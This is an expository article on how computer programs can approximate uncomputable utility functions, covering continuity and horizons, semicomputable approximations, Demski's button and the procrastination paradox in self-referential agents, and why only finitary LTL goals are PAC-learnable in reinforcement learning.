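# Approximating uncomputable utility functions with computer programs

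## What it takes for a program to approximate a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. Decision theory describes a rational agent as one that acts to maximize the expected value of this number. This definition does not require the number to be computable, and for some utility functions no computer program can calculate it. A simple example is the goal "press the button some day". A program that has watched the button go unpressed for a million years still cannot tell whether the agent will press it later.

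Mathematicians call such functions uncomputable. They appear in decision theory, in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards) and in the theory of ideal agents, whose best-known model, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, assumes unlimited computing power. A program that has to act on an uncomputable goal needs a computable function that is close to it. "Close" can mean several things, and the guarantees about the program's actions vary greatly depending on which meaning is used.

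### Histories, policies and expected utility

At each step, an agent takes one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many observations from its environment. A history is the infinite sequence of actions and observations, and a prefix is the part of it up to some finite time. A utility function u assigns a real number u(h) to each history h. In reinforcement learning, the observation includes a reward, and u(h) is usually a weighted sum of the rewards along h.

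A policy is a rule that gives the next action after each prefix, possibly with some randomness. An environment gives the probability of each next observation after a prefix and an action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies the action and observation probabilities step by step to get the probability of each prefix. The prefix probabilities together determine a probability distribution over histories. The expected utility of a policy π, written V(π), is the average of u under that distribution.

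A best policy need not exist. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that amounts to a ticket the agent can cash once. The ticket is worth 1 − 1/t at step t, and nothing if the agent never cashes it. Waiting one more step always increases the payoff, but an agent that always waits gets 0. For this reason, much of the theory uses ε-optimal policies, whose expected utility is within ε of the highest value that policies can reach or approach. Cashing the ticket at step 100, for example, yields 0.99 and is 0.01-optimal.

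### Reading an endless input

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite set of rules. When the input is a history, the whole infinite history is on the machine's input tape. The machine can read any distance along the tape, but in finite time it reads only a prefix. The function u is computable on histories if a single such machine, given any history h and any error bound ε > 0, halts with a number within ε of u(h).

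Textbooks often describe an equivalent device, the Type-2 machine, which never halts and keeps writing output. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) define an objective as computable if such a machine can write a sequence of fractions whose nth term lies within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value. The key restriction, according to *Closed Sets and Operators thereon* (2017), is that the machine cannot revise anything it has written after reading a prefix of its input.

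Suppose the machine, run on h with error bound ε, halts with the answer q after reading n steps. On any other history h′ that starts with the same n steps, it reads the same symbols and so halts with the same q. Since q must be within ε of both u(h) and u(h′), these differ by at most 2ε. This holds for every ε > 0, so u is continuous, which means that for every history and every margin there is a prefix after which nothing can change the utility by more than the margin. In Wyeth and Hutter's version of the condition, the highest and lowest utilities that any continuation of a prefix of h can bring must both converge to u(h) as the prefix grows.

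The ticket fails this test on the history in which the agent never cashes it. However long the agent has waited, the worst continuation is worth 0 and others are worth nearly 1, so the gap never closes. The eventual button press fails in the same way.

Even an oracle, an imaginary device in computability theory that answers some fixed uncomputable question on request, would not remove this limit. A machine with an oracle still answers after reading a finite prefix of its input, so it can compute only continuous functions of endless inputs, as *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* shows. Conversely, *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) notes that every continuous function is computable relative to some oracle. A utility function can therefore be out of reach for two different reasons. Its value may depend on the endless remainder of the history, in which case no oracle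 helps, or a short prefix may determine the value closely enough, but no program can compute it.

### One horizon for each error bound

If a utility function is continuous, a long enough prefix of a history determines its utility to within ε, but the length needed can vary between histories. If there are finitely many actions and observations, one length works for all histories. A horizon for ε is a length such that any two histories that agree up to that length differ in utility by at most ε.

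A computable u has a horizon for every ε because its machine halts on every history. When the machine runs with the bound ε/2, the prefixes it reads past form a tree, and each has finitely many one-step extensions. If the tree were infinite, it would contain an endless path by Kőnig's lemma, and that path would be a history on which the machine never halts. The tree is therefore finite, so there is a depth beyond which the machine never reads. Two histories that agree up to that depth get the same answer, which is within ε/2 of both utilities.

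A program can also find the horizon. The procedure in Yang and colleagues' paper tries length 1, then 2, then 3, and at each length runs the machine on every prefix of that length, giving up on the length as soon as some run tries to read past the end. The first length at which no run does so is a horizon, and the tree argument guarantees that the search will reach one. (The machine's error bound has to be half the margin, since two utilities that share an approximation may lie on opposite sides of it.)

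Without finiteness, a computable utility function may have no single horizon that works for every history. Suppose the first observation could be any whole number m above 1, and the utility were 1 if the agent rests at step m and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this utility exactly by reading m and waiting for step m, but no single horizon covers every m. Finiteness also makes every computable utility function bounded, because a machine that approximates it to within an error of 1 has only finitely many prefixes to handle and so gives only finitely many answers.

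Discounted reward is the standard example. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the utility be r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is some number between 0 and 1. Two histories that agree for n steps can differ only in the later rewards, and those add up to at most

γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + … = γⁿ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, this requires 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.001, so the shortest sufficient horizon is 66 steps. With γ = 0.99 and the same error, it requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0001, and the horizon is 917 steps. The horizon grows by more than a factor of ten because the higher discount factor makes the future count for longer and also makes the total at stake ten times larger.

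Discounting need not be geometric. Any weights with a finite sum make the utility continuous, though some do it much more slowly:

| Weight on the reward at step t | Horizon for error 0.01 | Horizon for error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ | 917 | 1,146 |
| 1/t² | 100 | 1,000 |

Under geometric discounting an extra decimal place costs a fixed number of further steps. Under the weights 1/t² it multiplies the horizon by ten.

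Published horizons can look shorter than these because Leike, for example, measures the error as a share of the total weight. Keeping the error within one per cent of the total takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. But at γ = 0.99, one per cent of the total is a whole unit of reward, as much as the first step can contribute. A program can also answer to within 0.01 before it reaches the horizon. If it adds half of the largest possible remainder to the sum so far, it needs only 59 steps at γ = 0.9 and 848 at γ = 0.99.

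### Guesses that come without an error bound

A utility function can be continuous and still uncomputable. For example, suppose an agent goes through a list of all computer programs and, at step t, answers yes or no to whether the t-th program ever halts, earning 2⁻ᵗ if it is right. This utility is continuous because later answers matter little. After the first ten, all the remaining answers together are worth less than 0.001. It is uncomputable because no program can determine for every t whether the t-th program halts, so no program can mark all the answers correctly.

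No program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* traces the problem to Alan Turing's paper of 1937 and proves the result by contradiction. Suppose a program H could decide this. Then we could write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. G loops forever if the program halts, and halts if it does not. When G is given its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The result also holds for programs that take no input, like those in the quiz, because any input can be built into the program.

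A machine that computed the quiz utility would be such an H. If two histories differ only in the agent's t-th answer, the one with the right answer has a utility higher by 2⁻ᵗ. Computing both utilities to within a quarter of 2⁻ᵗ would therefore show which answer is right, and so whether the t-th program halts.

Programs can still approximate the quiz utility in weaker senses, and which sense applies depends on how the quiz is scored. Suppose first that the agent earns credit only for correct yes answers. At stage k, the approximating program runs the first k programs on the list for k steps each and credits the agent for every yes about a program that has already halted. As k grows, the estimate never falls, and it converges to the true utility. The estimate does not show how close it is to the true utility, because a program that has run for a billion steps may halt on the next one. A function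 that can be approximated in this way is called lower semicomputable. In Wyeth and Hutter's definition, as in this example, each stage reads only a finite part of the history.

If only correct "no" answers count, the natural approximation starts by counting every "no" as correct, including answers not yet read, and subtracts an answer's contribution when the program it concerns halts. The estimates only fall, so the function is upper semicomputable. A function that is both lower and upper semicomputable is computable, because a program can run the rising and falling estimates side by side and stop when the gap between them is within the error bound.

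The original quiz, which counts both yes and no answers, is neither lower nor upper semicomputable. A program can start by guessing that nothing ever halts and correct that guess whenever something does. Each correction raises the estimate if the agent said yes and lowers it if the agent said no. Each program on the list needs at most one correction, so the estimates settle down, which makes the function limit computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare the approximating program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any point to get its current answer. The answer is close if the algorithm has run long enough, but the user doesn't know how long that is. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be at least limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

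For many problems, no program can make guesses that always settle on the right answer. One example is deciding whether the t-th program halts on every input. A program could try the inputs in turn, guessing no while it waits and yes each time a run finishes, but if the t-th program always halts, those guesses would flip forever. No cleverer scheme makes the guesses settle correctly for every program. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies such problems by counting alternating quantifiers. "The program halts" means that there is a number of steps after which it has stopped, so the problem needs one "there is" and belongs to the class Σ₁. "The program never halts" needs one "for all" and belongs to Π₁. "The program halts on every input" means that for all inputs there is a number of steps after which it has stopped, which puts it in Π₂. Stephen Kleene proved in 1943 that every level of the hierarchy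 contains problems found at no lower one. The limit computable problems are those with both a two-quantifier description that opens with "there is" and another that opens with "for all", a class written Δ₂. Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma of 1959 supplies the main step in that result. Leike and Hutter note that an ordinary Turing machine can reach no higher than Δ₂, even by approximation.

On infinite histories, utility functions that meet only the weaker grades of computability also need not be continuous. For example, the function that is 1 if a button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise is lower semicomputable, because a program can output 0 until a press appears in the history and 1 from then on. Lower semicomputable functions still satisfy half of the definition of continuity, since if u(h) exceeds some number, a finite prefix of h guarantees that it does, whatever comes later. Limit computable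 functions need not satisfy even that half.

Probabilities come in these grades as well, and one probability assignment, the universal prior, appears throughout the theory of ideal agents. It is built on self-delimiting programs, which are written so that no program is the beginning of another and a machine reading one bit by bit can tell where it ends. If a fair coin toss decides each bit, the chance of getting a particular program of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ. No two programs can both come up, so these chances sum to at most 1. A universal prior uses such chances as weights to cover all programs while favouring short ones. Wyeth and Hutter give an environment ν the weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for ν. In the original version, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences, the probability of a string x is the chance that a universal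 machine (one that can run any program) prints something beginning with x when its input is coin tosses. No program can compute this chance, but one can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ whenever one of length ℓ finishes printing x.

### From a close approximation to a good policy

Let u₁, u₂, u₃, … be successive approximations to u. They converge pointwise if the error goes to zero on each history separately. They converge uniformly if each approximation has a single error bound that holds for all histories, and these bounds go to zero. The difference matters a lot when choosing a policy, because the choice involves comparing many histories using the same approximation.

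A second ticket is worth 0.5 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, so its utility function has a horizon of only one step. For n ≥ 2, let uₙ be the same function, except that it wrongly assigns a value of 1 to cashing the ticket at step n. In any history the agent cashes the ticket at one step or never, so at most one of the uₙ is wrong about that history, and the uₙ converge pointwise to the true utility function. Yet the best policy according to uₙ is to hold the ticket until step n, when it is worthless, so the loss is 0.5 for every n.

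A uniform bound rules this out. Suppose a function w is within ε of u on every history, and let W(π) be the expected value of w under policy π. The average of errors no larger than ε is itself no larger than ε, so V(π) and W(π) differ by at most ε for every policy, whatever the environment. Let ρ be a policy that maximises W exactly, and let π be any rival. Then

V(ρ) ≥ W(ρ) − ε ≥ W(π) − ε ≥ V(π) − 2ε.

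Each outer step replaces a true value with an approximate one, or the reverse, and lowers the bound by ε. The middle step holds because ρ is best for W. So ρ is within 2ε of optimal. If ρ is only ε-optimal for w, then W(ρ) ≥ W(π) − ε, so the middle step lowers the bound by another ε and ρ is within 3ε of optimal.

Neither constant can be smaller. Let ε be 0.1, and suppose the agent chooses between two doors worth 0.6 and 0.4. The approximation may value both at 0.5, so an agent that maximises it exactly may take the worse door and lose 0.2, or 2ε. Now suppose the doors are worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the approximation values them at 0.5 and 0.4. The worse door is then 0.1-optimal by the approximation, but taking it loses 0.3, or 3ε. Yang and colleagues use a bound of this kind to prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for any computable objective, but they give 2ε for the ε-optimal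 case, where the bound should be 3ε. The theorem still holds, because the proof can set the approximation's error to a third of the final target instead of half.

The 3ε case is also the usual one for programs. If w depends only on the first n steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies to compare, and in a computable environment a program can estimate the expected value of each to any desired accuracy. But it cannot in general confirm that two real numbers are exactly equal, so it may never establish which policy is exactly optimal. If every estimate is accurate to within ε/2, picking the policy with the highest estimate gives an ε-optimal one. The search can still take an enormous amount of computation, since with two actions and two observations, the 66 steps of the discounting example allow about 5 × 10³⁹ prefixes.

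Halting programs can approximate a utility function uniformly to any accuracy exactly when the function is continuous, whether or not it is computable. Given a horizon for ε, a finite table with one value for each prefix of that length is accurate to ε everywhere, and a program can contain the table. For the halting quiz at an error of 0.001, the table needs only ten correct answers. Some list of ten yeses and noes is correct, so the program exists, but there is no general method for finding the right list for an arbitrary error bound. The stage-by-stage guesses for the quiz converge uniformly. Once every program among the first ten that will ever halt has done so, the error stays below 0.001 on all histories, and an exact maximiser of the current estimate is within 0.002 of optimal. However, there is no general method for recognising when that stage has arrived. If a continuous utility function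 has approximations that only rise, Dini's theorem implies that they also converge uniformly.

A uniform bound is sufficient but not necessary for good policies. The earlier ticket, worth 1 − 1/t if cashed at step t, is an example. Suppose uₙ counts the ticket only if the agent cashes it by step n. Then for every n, uₙ is wrong by almost 1 on histories where the agent cashes the ticket very late. But the best policy for uₙ cashes it at step n, and so falls short of the ceiling by only 1/n.

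## A button that must be pressed some day

The ticket example shows that an approximation can be badly wrong about some histories and still lead to a good policy. A simpler goal makes it easier to see when this works. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) imagines an agent that may press a button on any day. The utility is 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 otherwise.

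We can write a history as a string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the first press and a 0 for every other day. A program can search for the 1 and output 10 when it finds it, but on the history 0000… it searches forever. Any program that halts on the all-zero history after reading n days gives the same answer when the first press comes on day n + 1. The utilities of these two histories differ by 20, so the answer is off by at least 10 on one of them. A program that always outputs 0 is off by exactly 10 on every history, and no halting program has a smaller worst-case error.

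Demski points out that adding the agent's source code to the history would not help in general, because no general method can determine from the code whether the agent will ever press the button. We could make the function computable by starting each history with an extra symbol that records whether the agent ever presses the button. But the agent could never read that symbol, because it only observes whether it has pressed it so far.

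### A cautious cut-off and a hopeful one

A program that stops reading after day n needs a rule for histories in which the button has not been pressed by then. The cautious rule outputs −10, the utility if the button is never pressed, and the hopeful rule outputs 10, the utility if it is pressed later.

The cautious approximation converges on every history. If the first press comes on day t, the output is correct for every cut-off from t onwards, and if no press ever comes, the output is correct for every cut-off. But for any cut-off n, the error is 20 on a history whose first press comes on day n + 1. The worst error is therefore 20 however large n is, which is twice that of the program that always outputs 0.

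The hopeful approximation gives 10 to every history, whether or not it contains a press by day n, so the cut-off makes no difference. This value is right for every history that contains a press. On the all-zero history it is off by 20 for every n, so the approximation does not converge there.

The cautious rule is far better for choosing a policy, even though it is wrong about infinitely many histories for each n and the hopeful rule is wrong about only one. The best policies under the cautious rule are those that are certain to press by day n, and all of them earn the full 10. Under the hopeful rule all policies tie, including never pressing, which earns −10. If pressing reduces the agent's utility by even 0.01, never pressing becomes the best policy under the hopeful rule.

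The cautious rule works because it never overestimates. Let u₁, u₂, u₃, … be approximations that are at most u on every history and converge to u pointwise, and suppose all the utilities lie within fixed bounds. Let Vₙ(π) be the expected value of uₙ under policy π, and let ρₙ be a policy that maximises it. (One exists if uₙ depends only on the first n days.) Then for any rival policy π,

V(ρₙ) ≥ Vₙ(ρₙ) ≥ Vₙ(π).

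The first inequality holds because uₙ never exceeds u, and the second because ρₙ is best for uₙ. By the dominated convergence theorem, Vₙ(π) converges to V(π) as n grows. We can choose π with V(π) as close to the ceiling as we like, so the true values of the policies ρₙ converge to the ceiling, even without a uniform error bound.

This convergence can be slow. If an agent has a 1/100 chance of pressing the button each day until it does, it will almost certainly press it some day, so its true expected utility is 10. With a cut-off at day 100, the cautious estimate is only about 2.7, because there is a 37 per cent chance that the agent has not pressed the button by then. With a cut-off at day 1,000, the estimate is above 9.99.

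The cut-off an agent needs also depends on its environment. Suppose a lock covers the button until day 1,000. With a cut-off at day 100, the cautious rule gives every policy −10, so the agent has no reason to prefer one that eventually presses. A cut-off at day 1,000 solves this, but it would fail if the lock lasted longer. An agent that does not know how long the lock lasts cannot tell whether its cut-off is late enough.

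### A gain from waiting

In Demski's example it makes no difference when the agent presses the button, but the ticket in Wyeth and Hutter's Example 15 is worth more the longer the agent waits, since cashing it at step t yields 1 − 1/t. If cashing it counts as the press, the best policy under the cautious cut-off presses on day n and gets 0.9 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100. These policies come as close to 1 as we like, but no policy reaches it.

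Taking the limit of these policies removes the cut-off, but the resulting policy never presses the button. On day 50, for example, every policy with a cut-off above 50 waits, so the limit policy waits too. The same is true of every other day. The limit policy therefore earns 0, although the policies that converge to it earn amounts that approach 1.

If the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy always exists. Take a sequence of deterministic policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Among those, infinitely many also choose the same action after each possible first step. Repeating this for later steps and picking one policy at each stage, further along the original sequence each time, gives a sequence that converges to a limit policy. If m is a horizon for ε, two policies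 that act alike for the first m steps differ in expected utility by at most ε. The limit policy's expected utility therefore equals the supremum, so it is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter use this kind of argument to prove that their generalised version of AIXI has an optimal policy whenever the utility function is continuous.

The hopeful rule does badly on the ticket as well. Suppose it values an unpressed button at 1, the limit that the values of later presses approach. Its error is then below 1/n on every history that contains a press, but 1 on the history without one. The policies it scores highest are those that wait past day n, whether they press the button afterwards or never do. The error on that one history is enough to make never pressing, which is worthless, look as good as any other policy.

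A cautious cut-off works only if its date stays fixed. If the agent makes a new plan every morning and looks ten days ahead, then on day 1 it plans to press on day 11, on day 2 it plans to press on day 12, and it never presses. It can avoid this by pressing as soon as further waiting could add no more than ε. With Demski's original button, looking ten days ahead produces a tie between pressing today and pressing tomorrow, so an agent that breaks ties by waiting also never presses.

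A known final day does not give a natural date for pressing the button. *An optimal stopping paradox*, a post about when to sell a company, considers an agent with a finite lifetime. The agent's best plan is to wait until the end of that lifetime, so the best waiting time grows without limit as the lifetime grows.

The gain from waiting can also come from the environment. Suppose the utility is 10 if a light ever comes on and −10 if it never does. A first press on day t turns on the light with probability 1 − 1/t, and later presses do nothing. Pressing first on day t has expected utility 10 − 20/t, so again there is no best day. Whether an "eventually" goal has an optimal policy thus depends on the environment as well as the goal.

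An agent that never stops to collect its winnings can do worse than one that earns nothing. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a game in which an agent starts with winnings of 2 and, on each turn, either quits or flips a fair coin. Heads multiplies the winnings by a fixed number greater than 2. If the kth flip is tails, the agent loses its winnings and a further k. With a multiplier of 3, an agent that plans to quit after ten heads has one chance in 1,024 of collecting 118,098, and its expected gain is about 113. Planning one more flip always raises the expected gain, but an agent that never quits is almost certain to flip tails eventually, and it loses 2 on average. Casper also describes a store of utility that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount of utility to maintain, so an agent that never draws on it keeps losing that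 amount forever.

### The procrastination paradox

The button comes from an earlier problem about agents that reason about their own future decisions. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this problem the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent wants someone to press the button and does not care when. If it does not press the button today, it will face the same choice tomorrow with the same source code. It presses by default and does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good.

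The agent reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting still leads to a press. Since the button eventually gets pressed in both cases, the agent concludes that waiting today is as good as pressing today, so it waits. It repeats this argument every day and never presses the button.

The argument depends on the agent trusting its own future proofs. To carry it out formally, the agent needs a theory T (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that can prove that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can already prove S. A theory that can prove this implication for every statement can therefore prove "0 = 1", so it is inconsistent.

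An agent could instead use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC does not prove that its own theorems are true, so the argument for waiting fails and the agent presses today. But the agent also cannot justify harmless changes to its own code, because it cannot show that its successor's proofs will be reliable. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that removing it must not bring the paradox back.

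One partial solution is a hierarchy of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the assumption that T₀'s proofs are correct, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven such steps it reaches T₀ and cannot justify another. If each delay uses up one level, the agent with the button can delay at most seven times before it has to press. The hierarchy therefore works like a fixed cut-off, but it also limits how many times the agent can justify rewriting itself.

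An endless chain of theories, each of which proves that the next one is sound (proves only true statements), would remove this limit. But *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from a December 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which implies that such chains can't guarantee the button is pressed. If the theories all extend Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, they can be true only of number systems with extra elements larger than every ordinary whole number. Such a theory can be consistent and still prove that the agent presses the button on some day, even if the agent doesn't press it on day 1, day 2 or any other ordinary day.

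Some goals require less trust. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from the same workshop, Fallenstein constructs an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. This is enough for goals such as "never destroy the world", if a program can simulate the world. Suppose the next theory proved that the agent never destroys the world, but the agent does so on day 50. The next theory could also prove that the world is destroyed, by simulating the first 50 days, so it would be inconsistent. The current theory proves that the next theory is consistent, so it also proves that the agent never destroys the world if the next theory proves it. The method fails for "press the button some day", because no finite simulation can refute a false proof that the button will be pressed.

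Fallenstein and Soares use a chain of this kind for discounted rewards. To prove that one action's discounted total is at least as high as another's, the agent can prove a claim about every pair of dates: the first action's rewards up to one date, plus the most it could bring afterwards, are at least the second action's rewards up to the other date. A program can check each pair by a finite calculation if the rewards, the discount factors and the sum of those factors are computable fractions. The claim therefore has the same form as "never destroy the world", and the agent can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

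Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. There is one agent for each day. An agent must press if the probability that a later agent presses is below 1; otherwise it may press or wait. Suppose the probability of a press on day i or later were below 1. The probability of a press after day i would also be below 1, so agent i would have to press. But then the probability of a press on day i or later would be 1, a contradiction. On every day, the oracle must therefore assign probability 1 to a later press. The agents are then free to wait, and if they all do, nothing in the rules contradicts the oracle's answer.

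This is the hopeful rule again. For Demski's button, the value of an unpressed button today should equal either 10, for pressing it now, or its value tomorrow, whichever is larger. A value of 10 on every day satisfies this equation even if nobody ever presses the button. A final day on which an unpressed button is worth −10 would prevent this, because the agent would have to press it by then. One commenter on the post similarly argues that the chain of agents has no last member, and that someone would eventually press the button if the universe were finite or there were a built-in countdown.

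More recent work on trust between an agent and its successors has moved from proofs to expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose the policy they would have wanted to commit to in advance. It proves that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, provided that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. The agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility, but no such policy exists for the ticket, so the definition does not determine what the agent does.

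### Ruling such preferences out

Someone who thinks utility functions should be computable can cite this as support, since that requirement excludes the button goal and with it the paradox. Demski anticipates this argument. In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions and thinks researchers should first understand the computable case properly. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thinks it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems, since many methods of reasoning fail on them and infinite situations seem unlikely.

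Continuity would be enough to restore an optimal policy, and discounting is the usual way to achieve continuity. If we multiply the ticket's payoff at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, the best policy is to press at about step 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the agent presses at step 4, for an undiscounted payoff of 0.75. With γ = 0.999, it presses at step 32, for about 0.97. The discount factor determines when the agent presses, but we have no basis in the original goal for choosing one factor over another. Discounting also fails if payoffs grow too fast. With γ = 0.9 and a payoff that doubles at every step, the discounted payoff still grows by 80 per cent per step, so the agent keeps waiting.

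Some people's preferences may not be continuous. In the discussion of the reflective-oracle post, one participant asks whether a flourishing human civilisation could last long enough before dying out that the outcome would be almost as good as lasting indefinitely. If the utility function is continuous, some finite length of time must be long enough. Someone who would regard extinction as a large loss however late it came has a utility function that no program can compute.

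Demski answers that anyone who considers the button goal legitimate has a reason to give up the requirement of computability. In Demski's view, an agent needs expectations about events, which it can revise as it observes more, but it does not need to calculate the utility of a whole history. Such an agent would press the simple button at once if it had any doubt about whether it would press later, since waiting brings no benefit.

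This does not solve the version in which the agent gains by waiting. Demski concedes that the agent could still put off pressing the button forever, even if its beliefs came from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that limits how far bettors can exploit them. Logical induction does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs about when it will press the button converge to the truth, so the agent could keep expecting to press it, never do so, and remain coherent. Demski counts this as a possible alignment problem because the system's builders might object strongly to what it does. Demski leaves open how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

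## Goals without a deadline in reinforcement learning

An agent that does not know how long a lock covers its button cannot tell whether its cut-off is late enough. This is normal in reinforcement learning, because the agent starts without knowing its environment's probabilities and has to estimate them by trial. Researchers often write goals like pressing the button in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying how computer systems should behave.

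An LTL formula combines simple statements about the environment's current state, such as "the pole is up", using "not", "and", "or" and operators that refer to time. "Next" means at the following step, "always" means at every step from now on, and "eventually" means now or at some later step. "A until B" means that B happens at some point and A holds at every step before it. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", driving a car out of a valley is "eventually at the goal", and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is "eventually always up".

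A formula is true or false of a whole history, so we can treat it as a utility function that is 1 on the histories that satisfy it and 0 on the rest. A policy's expected utility is then the probability that the resulting history satisfies the formula.

### Which goals a prefix can settle

In 1987 Zohar Manna and Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into classes, which match the grades of approximation from the first section quite closely:

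| Class | Example | How well a program can approximate the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | up now and at the next step | computable |
| Guarantee | eventually at the goal | lower semicomputable |
| Safety | always up | upper semicomputable |
| Obligation | eventually at the goal, and always up | limit computable |
| Recurrence | at the goal infinitely often | not even limit computable |
| Persistence | eventually always up | not even limit computable |

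A seventh class, reactivity, contains all combinations of recurrence and persistence formulas. A formula is finitary if, after some fixed number of steps, every history has permanently satisfied or permanently failed it. Since the only utilities are 0 and 1, a horizon that keeps the error below 1 determines whether the formula is satisfied, so the finitary formulas are exactly the continuous ones.

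To see why recurrence is so hard, suppose a program makes a series of guesses about whether the agent visits the goal infinitely often, reading a finite prefix of the history for each guess. Suppose also that the guesses always converge to the right answer, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. If the agent stays away from the goal for long enough, a guess must drop below 1/4, because the right answer would be 0 if it stayed away forever. If the agent then keeps visiting the goal, a later guess must rise above 3/4. Switching between the two behaviours each time the guess crosses the threshold produces a history with infinitely many visits, but the guesses never converge. The argument does not depend on what the program can compute, so an oracle would not help either.

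### Two environments that look the same

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process. The process has finitely many states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent samples transitions, can return to the start at any time, and then outputs a policy.

A goal is learnable with a guarantee if there is an algorithm that, for any ε and δ, outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ after N samples. N may depend only on ε, δ, the goal and the numbers of states and actions, and not on the transition probabilities, because the agent cannot know them beforehand. Such an algorithm is called probably approximately correct (PAC).

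Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. Their counterexample for "eventually reach h" uses two environments with the same three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. The agent can never leave h or q.

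In each environment, repeating the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is. The agent leaves g with probability p at every step whatever it does, and the action it takes when it leaves determines where it ends up. Since that action has opposite results in the two environments, a policy's probabilities of reaching h in them add up to 1. No policy can therefore be ε-optimal in both for any ε below 1/2.

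Until the agent has seen an exit from g, its samples look the same in both environments, and its choice of policy can be right with a probability above 1/2 in at most one of them. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the environments the agent therefore fails with probability at least half of that, and a guarantee requires

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

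| Exit probability p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 | Samples needed for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 3,911 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | about 3.9 million |

Higher confidence takes few extra samples, but a rarer exit takes many more, and the required number grows without limit as p shrinks. The bound is exact for this pair of environments, because an agent that keeps sampling from g, and picks an action at random if it never sees an exit, needs no more samples than the table gives.

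Discounted reward avoids the problem because the choice of policy hardly matters in the environments that take longest to learn. Suppose the agent earns γᵗ⁻¹ for reaching h on step t. The best policy is worth p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.99, this is below 0.1 whenever p is below about 0.0011, so every policy is 0.1-optimal. For larger p, 1,450 samples are enough for δ = 0.1. The agent can therefore fix N at 1,450 without knowing p. For the goal "eventually reach h", however, the choice of policy matters just as much at p = 0.000001 as at p = 0.1.

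The proof extends the example to every formula that is not finitary. An LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, a device with finitely many internal states that reads the history step by step. If the formula is not finitary, the automaton has a loop that the history can follow for any number of rounds and then leave, and the formula has opposite truth values depending on whether the history stays in the loop forever or leaves. For "always up", the history stays in the loop while the pole is up and leaves when it falls. Yang and colleagues label the states of their two environments so that the history follows the loop while the agent remains in g, and the formula is true exactly when the agent reaches h, so the same lower bound applies.

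Conversely, the automaton for a finitary formula accepts or rejects within some fixed number of steps H. The learner can track the automaton's state along with the environment's and receive a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a deadline, for which algorithms with guarantees already existed.

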